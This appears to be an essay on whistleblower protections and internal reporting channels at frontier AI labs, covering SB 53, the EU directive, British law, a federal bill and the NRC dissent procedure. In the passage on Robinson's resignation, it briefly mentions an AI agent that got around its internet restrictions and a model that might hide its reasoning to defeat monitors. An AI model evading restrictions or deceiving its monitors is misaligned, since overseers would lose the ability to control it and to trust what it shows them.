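The letter asked for clear rules on contact with outside organisations, which Mowshowitz thought would be an important early test of OpenAI's intentions. The evaluators' terms include some rules of this kind. Apollo may speak freely to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

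These terms at least make clear what an employee is allowed to do, and Korbak and Balesni said they had lacked that clarity. They suit a researcher who has been asked to explain a test, but not one who has found something a manager wants to hide, because the company would probably learn who wanted to talk before the evaluator heard the details.

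## Reporting channels and whistleblower law

An employee who finds something a manager wants to hide can tell an embedded evaluator, a superior, a hotline, a director, a regulator or a reporter. Whistleblower law determines which of these disclosures an employer may punish. For most private-sector workers in the United States, it protects reports of illegal acts. A lab may break its own safety policy without breaking the law, and an employee who reports it may then have no protection.

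*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that America has no single whistleblower law. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a rule, but private-sector protections usually cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. The signatories of "A Right to Warn" complained about this gap in 2024, and most of it remains. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, protects staff of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. That could help someone at Alphabet or, since November 2026, at Anthropic, but only if the company had misled investors about its safety work. Most state laws also require a legal violation, though New York's does not.

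### What the labs promise their staff

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets any employee report a possible violation under a separate Raising Concerns Policy, and commits OpenAI to investigating. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy directs reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets out no reporting channel for staff, who have to rely on Google's general code of conduct.

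| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives a report | Managers, company departments or a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Managers, human resources or Google's compliance helpline |
| Can it be anonymous? | Yes, through the hotline | Yes | Yes, through the helpline |
| Does it reach the board? | The framework gives no route | Directors receive reports about the officer's own conduct, and the officer updates the board on serious cases | No route specific to AI safety |
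| Retaliation | Forbidden | Promises a policy that protects people who report | Forbidden |

Of the three safety frameworks, only Anthropic's specifies what happens when a complaint is about the person who receives complaints. All three companies promise not to retaliate, but each also decides whether a dismissal was retaliation.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They quoted the relevant text and gave their reasons for every score. They assessed speak-up culture as part of risk culture, one of six headings under governance. The median company scored 20 per cent on governance as a whole, while a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would have scored 75 per cent.

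These scores are based on written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not match practice. They also note that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could therefore score well on speak-up culture even if employees are afraid to use its hotline, or score badly because its framework doesn't mention a good one. The findings on independent oversight are more informative about reporting. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Without internal auditors or a risk executive, a complaint about a rushed launch is likely to go to the managers responsible for rushing it.

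### What California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to give staff at frontier labs their own whistleblower protection. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, had recommended such protections as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose. The law works as follows:

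- **Employees.** It covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Most other engineers, and contractors, fall outside it.
- **Danger.** They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They may also report a violation of the law's own rules for AI developers.
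- **Recipients.** They may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Reporters and outside evaluators are not on the list.
- **Remedy.** They can sue, ask a court for a quick order against retaliation, and recover legal fees if they win. Once they show that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without it.

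SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the law as well as those who report catastrophic risks. Sayidali and colleagues overlook reports of violations when they criticise the law for protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a large lab that breaks its own framework also breaks state law. The company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as one. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", so a lab can skip a test without breaking any rule if its framework made the test optional.

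Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in them. These requirements close much of the gap in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks, which had no route for reports to reach the board.

Making a framework enforceable may encourage companies to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their promises. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced several firm requirements with non-binding goals. It gave other reasons for the change, and there is no public evidence that the law influenced it.

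### Europe and Britain

Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. It covers former staff, contractors and job applicants as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. A worker may go straight to the authorities instead, and the European Commission's AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool. The directive also protects some disclosures to the press, if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. In a dispute, the employer must prove that it punished the worker for a reason other than the report.

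Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a report must concern a breach of law. The AI Act makes a breach easier to establish because it requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce the most serious risks. In practice, the directive offers little protection to most researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they work in California, where American law determines whether an employer can dismiss them.

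Many of Google DeepMind's researchers work in London, where British law protects workers who report a reasonable belief that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no law has been broken. The disclosure must be in the public interest. Reporting to the employer or certain regulators is safest, since the conditions for going to the press are much stricter.

### The federal bill

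The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would create the first federal protection written for AI workers. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from his office, reports that 22 groups backed the bill and argues that severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from approaching the government.

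Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a bill that would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security lapses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They would have six years to file a claim but would receive no reward. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary of the bill, lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's own boss among the permitted recipients. It says a worker who suffers retaliation could get the job back with double back pay.

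The bill borrows the "substantial and specific" test from the law for federal employees. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have never read that phrase to require an employee to wait for a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The bill was still pending on 5 November. In June he and the Democrat Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Defense Daily's *Kaine* shows that Congress had not settled that bill by mid-November.

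If neither bill passes before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again. The next Congress may be more receptive, because Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), seem eager to investigate AI companies.

Congress could also weaken existing protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a House proposal to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If the final text displaced SB 53 without an equally strong whistleblower section, staff in California would be less protected than they are now.

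### One skipped test under each set of rules

Suppose a large lab has committed in its published framework that, before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. Managers who are behind schedule release a model without the test. Nobody is hurt, but a researcher on the safety team reports the missing test to her supervisor and then to the authorities, and the lab dismisses her.

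| Rules | Is she protected? | What her case depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own policy | On paper | Whether managers keep their promise |
| Existing federal law | Probably not | Linking the missing test to a recognised wrong, such as misleading shareholders |
| SB 53 | Probably | Whether her job covers safety risks and the framework plainly required the test |
| EU directive | Probably, if she works in the EU | Whether skipping the test breached the AI Act |
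| British law | Probably, if she works in Britain | Whether she reasonably believed that the release endangered people |
| Federal bill, if passed | Possibly | Whether she can describe a specific danger that the lab ignored |

SB 53's whistleblower section covers lab employees who assess the risks of models, but not those who train them. An older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of a state statute. Since SB 53 requires a lab to follow its own framework, an employee who trains models and reports that the lab broke its framework would have a good argument that the older law applies. SB 53 would not protect an employee in any job who went to METR or a newspaper instead of the authorities.

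An employee may know that her lab skipped a test but not what the test would have found. The federal bill would then be less useful to her than its broad wording suggests, because she would have to argue that releasing an untested model is itself a specific danger. That may be hard if earlier models passed the test easily.

### Differing professional opinions

Legal protection applies after an employer has punished someone. It does not settle whether the employee was right about the danger. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, has a procedure for that. Any of its employees who disagrees with the agency's position on a technical matter can file a differing professional opinion, which works in five steps:

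1. The employee sets out the disagreement in writing, usually after trying to resolve it informally.
2. The agency appoints a panel of three, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can suggest one of them.
3. The panel studies the question and reports its conclusions.
4. A senior manager makes a decision and explains it in writing.
5. The employee can appeal to a higher official.

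In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a similar procedure for an AI project run by the American government. She wants channels that have to resolve a disagreement rather than merely inform leaders of it. Internal auditors could form the panel, and a surrogate could argue the case so that the dissenter stays anonymous. She would also let any technical employee briefly halt a training run, much as a Toyota worker can stop the production line. Extending the pause would require increasingly senior approval.

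Alex Turner's proposal at Google would have benefited from the NRC's procedure, because somebody would have had to answer him in writing. But the NRC is a regulator and doesn't sell reactors, while the manager who makes the final decision at a private lab may also be responsible for the launch. A lab that copied the procedure would need to send appeals to a body without that conflict of interest, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

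### David Robinson's case for nuclear standards

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the start of October 2026 and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic*, criticising a safety system he had helped to build. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, an account of the essay in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

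Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding its faults in use and then improving the safeguards. He argued that trial and error guarantees some errors, and that they grow more serious as models become more capable. He pointed to the breach at Hugging Face and to the later agent that got around its internet restrictions. Monitoring software alerted employees in the second case but didn't shut the model down automatically, which it should have done.

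A former OpenAI safety employee wanted labs to work like nuclear plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy" and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he expected a major loss of control over AI to do far more harm than a single meltdown. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

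Redundancy helps most when safeguards fail for different reasons. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, about one in a thousand gets past all three. If all three rely on reading the model's written reasoning, a model that hides its reasoning may defeat them all, and the combined failure rate could be close to one in ten. Engineers understand how pumps and valves fail much better than anyone understands how an advanced model might deceive its monitors. C5N's *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI* reports that Robinson conceded he was still working out how to put his idea into practice.

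A good reporting channel could be one of those layers if people use it, since a worried employee can notice things that software misses.

### Who uses reporting channels, and what happens to them

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) studied internal whistleblowing reports from hundreds of American firms. Firms with more reports later faced fewer serious lawsuits and paid less to settle them. This is most likely because managers dealt with problems early, although staff at well-run firms may also be more willing to report.

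Evidence on retaliation is less encouraging. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined large American fraud cases and found that 82 per cent of the employees named as whistleblowers said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. The figure would probably be lower for routine reports to a hotline, because these employees exposed major frauds under their own names. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often discouraged government staff from using dissent channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even where agencies forbid it.

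Frontier labs have released almost no comparable information about employees' reports. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized, combined information about these reports every year, which should give a first idea of how many there are.

It is hard to tell from individual cases whether a company retaliated against an employee for raising concerns. Sayidali and colleagues cite a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denied the accusation. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, which led to a similar dispute. SB 53 and the EU directive shift the burden of proof to employers because a company usually holds the documents that could prove its motive.

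### The case against wide protection

A broad right to disclose could expose model designs or unpatched security flaws, and a thief or saboteur could claim to be a whistleblower. Employees can also be wrong. An alarming test result may come from a badly designed test, and a researcher may not know that another team has already fixed the problem.

The risk of leaking secrets is a strong reason not to protect employees who publish their concerns, but a much weaker reason not to protect those who report confidentially to officials. American law already lets employees reveal trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected legal violation. Extending this protection to reports of serious but legal dangers would give officials more secrets, so the agency receiving them would need secure systems and staff who understand the material.

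Investigating mistaken reports takes less work than it may seem. If three reviewers spend two weeks on each report, and only one report in 20 reveals a real fault, finding that fault takes 120 person-weeks. A lab with thousands of employees can spare that time. Delaying a training run is more expensive, so the power to stop one needs tighter limits than the right to report. Hastings-Woodhouse worries that someone could abuse that power to sabotage a project, and suggests instead that staff request a pause and auditors review the request quickly.

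Whistleblower laws generally protect employees whose beliefs were reasonable, even if they proved wrong. Otherwise, the researcher in the example could safely report the skipped test only if the model later turned out to be dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that even the "substantial and specific" standard may be too strict for AI, because experts disagree so widely about the risks. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That would easily cover the researcher, but it would also cover many speculative warnings, so it suits confidential reports better than public ones.

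### Why staff censor themselves

People often keep quiet even where the law would protect them. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed a small sample of 40 employees from various industries and found that 85 per cent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. They feared that colleagues would see them as troublemakers and that relationships would suffer, and many thought speaking up would change nothing. Whistleblower law addresses few of these fears, because a court can reverse a dismissal but cannot repair relationships with colleagues.

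*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) found that people also follow unwritten rules about speaking up that they may never have tested at their current workplace. Some believe that they need solid data or a solution before speaking up, that they must never go over their boss's head, or that they should not embarrass a manager in public. The belief that they need solid data is especially awkward at an AI lab, where the complaint may be that nobody has collected the data.

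Anonymity protects employees less on a small team. If only four people know that managers skipped a test, an anonymous report leaves four suspects, and its details may identify the author. Some employees may therefore wait for a colleague to report first, and each can take the others' silence as a sign that the problem isn't serious.

The monthly updates that SB 53 requires should make reporting feel less futile, since a person who reports at least learns whether anyone is investigating. Fear for one's career is harder to remove. A researcher who wins a retaliation suit may get her job back years later, but by then the lab will have released several more models and her former team may no longer exist.
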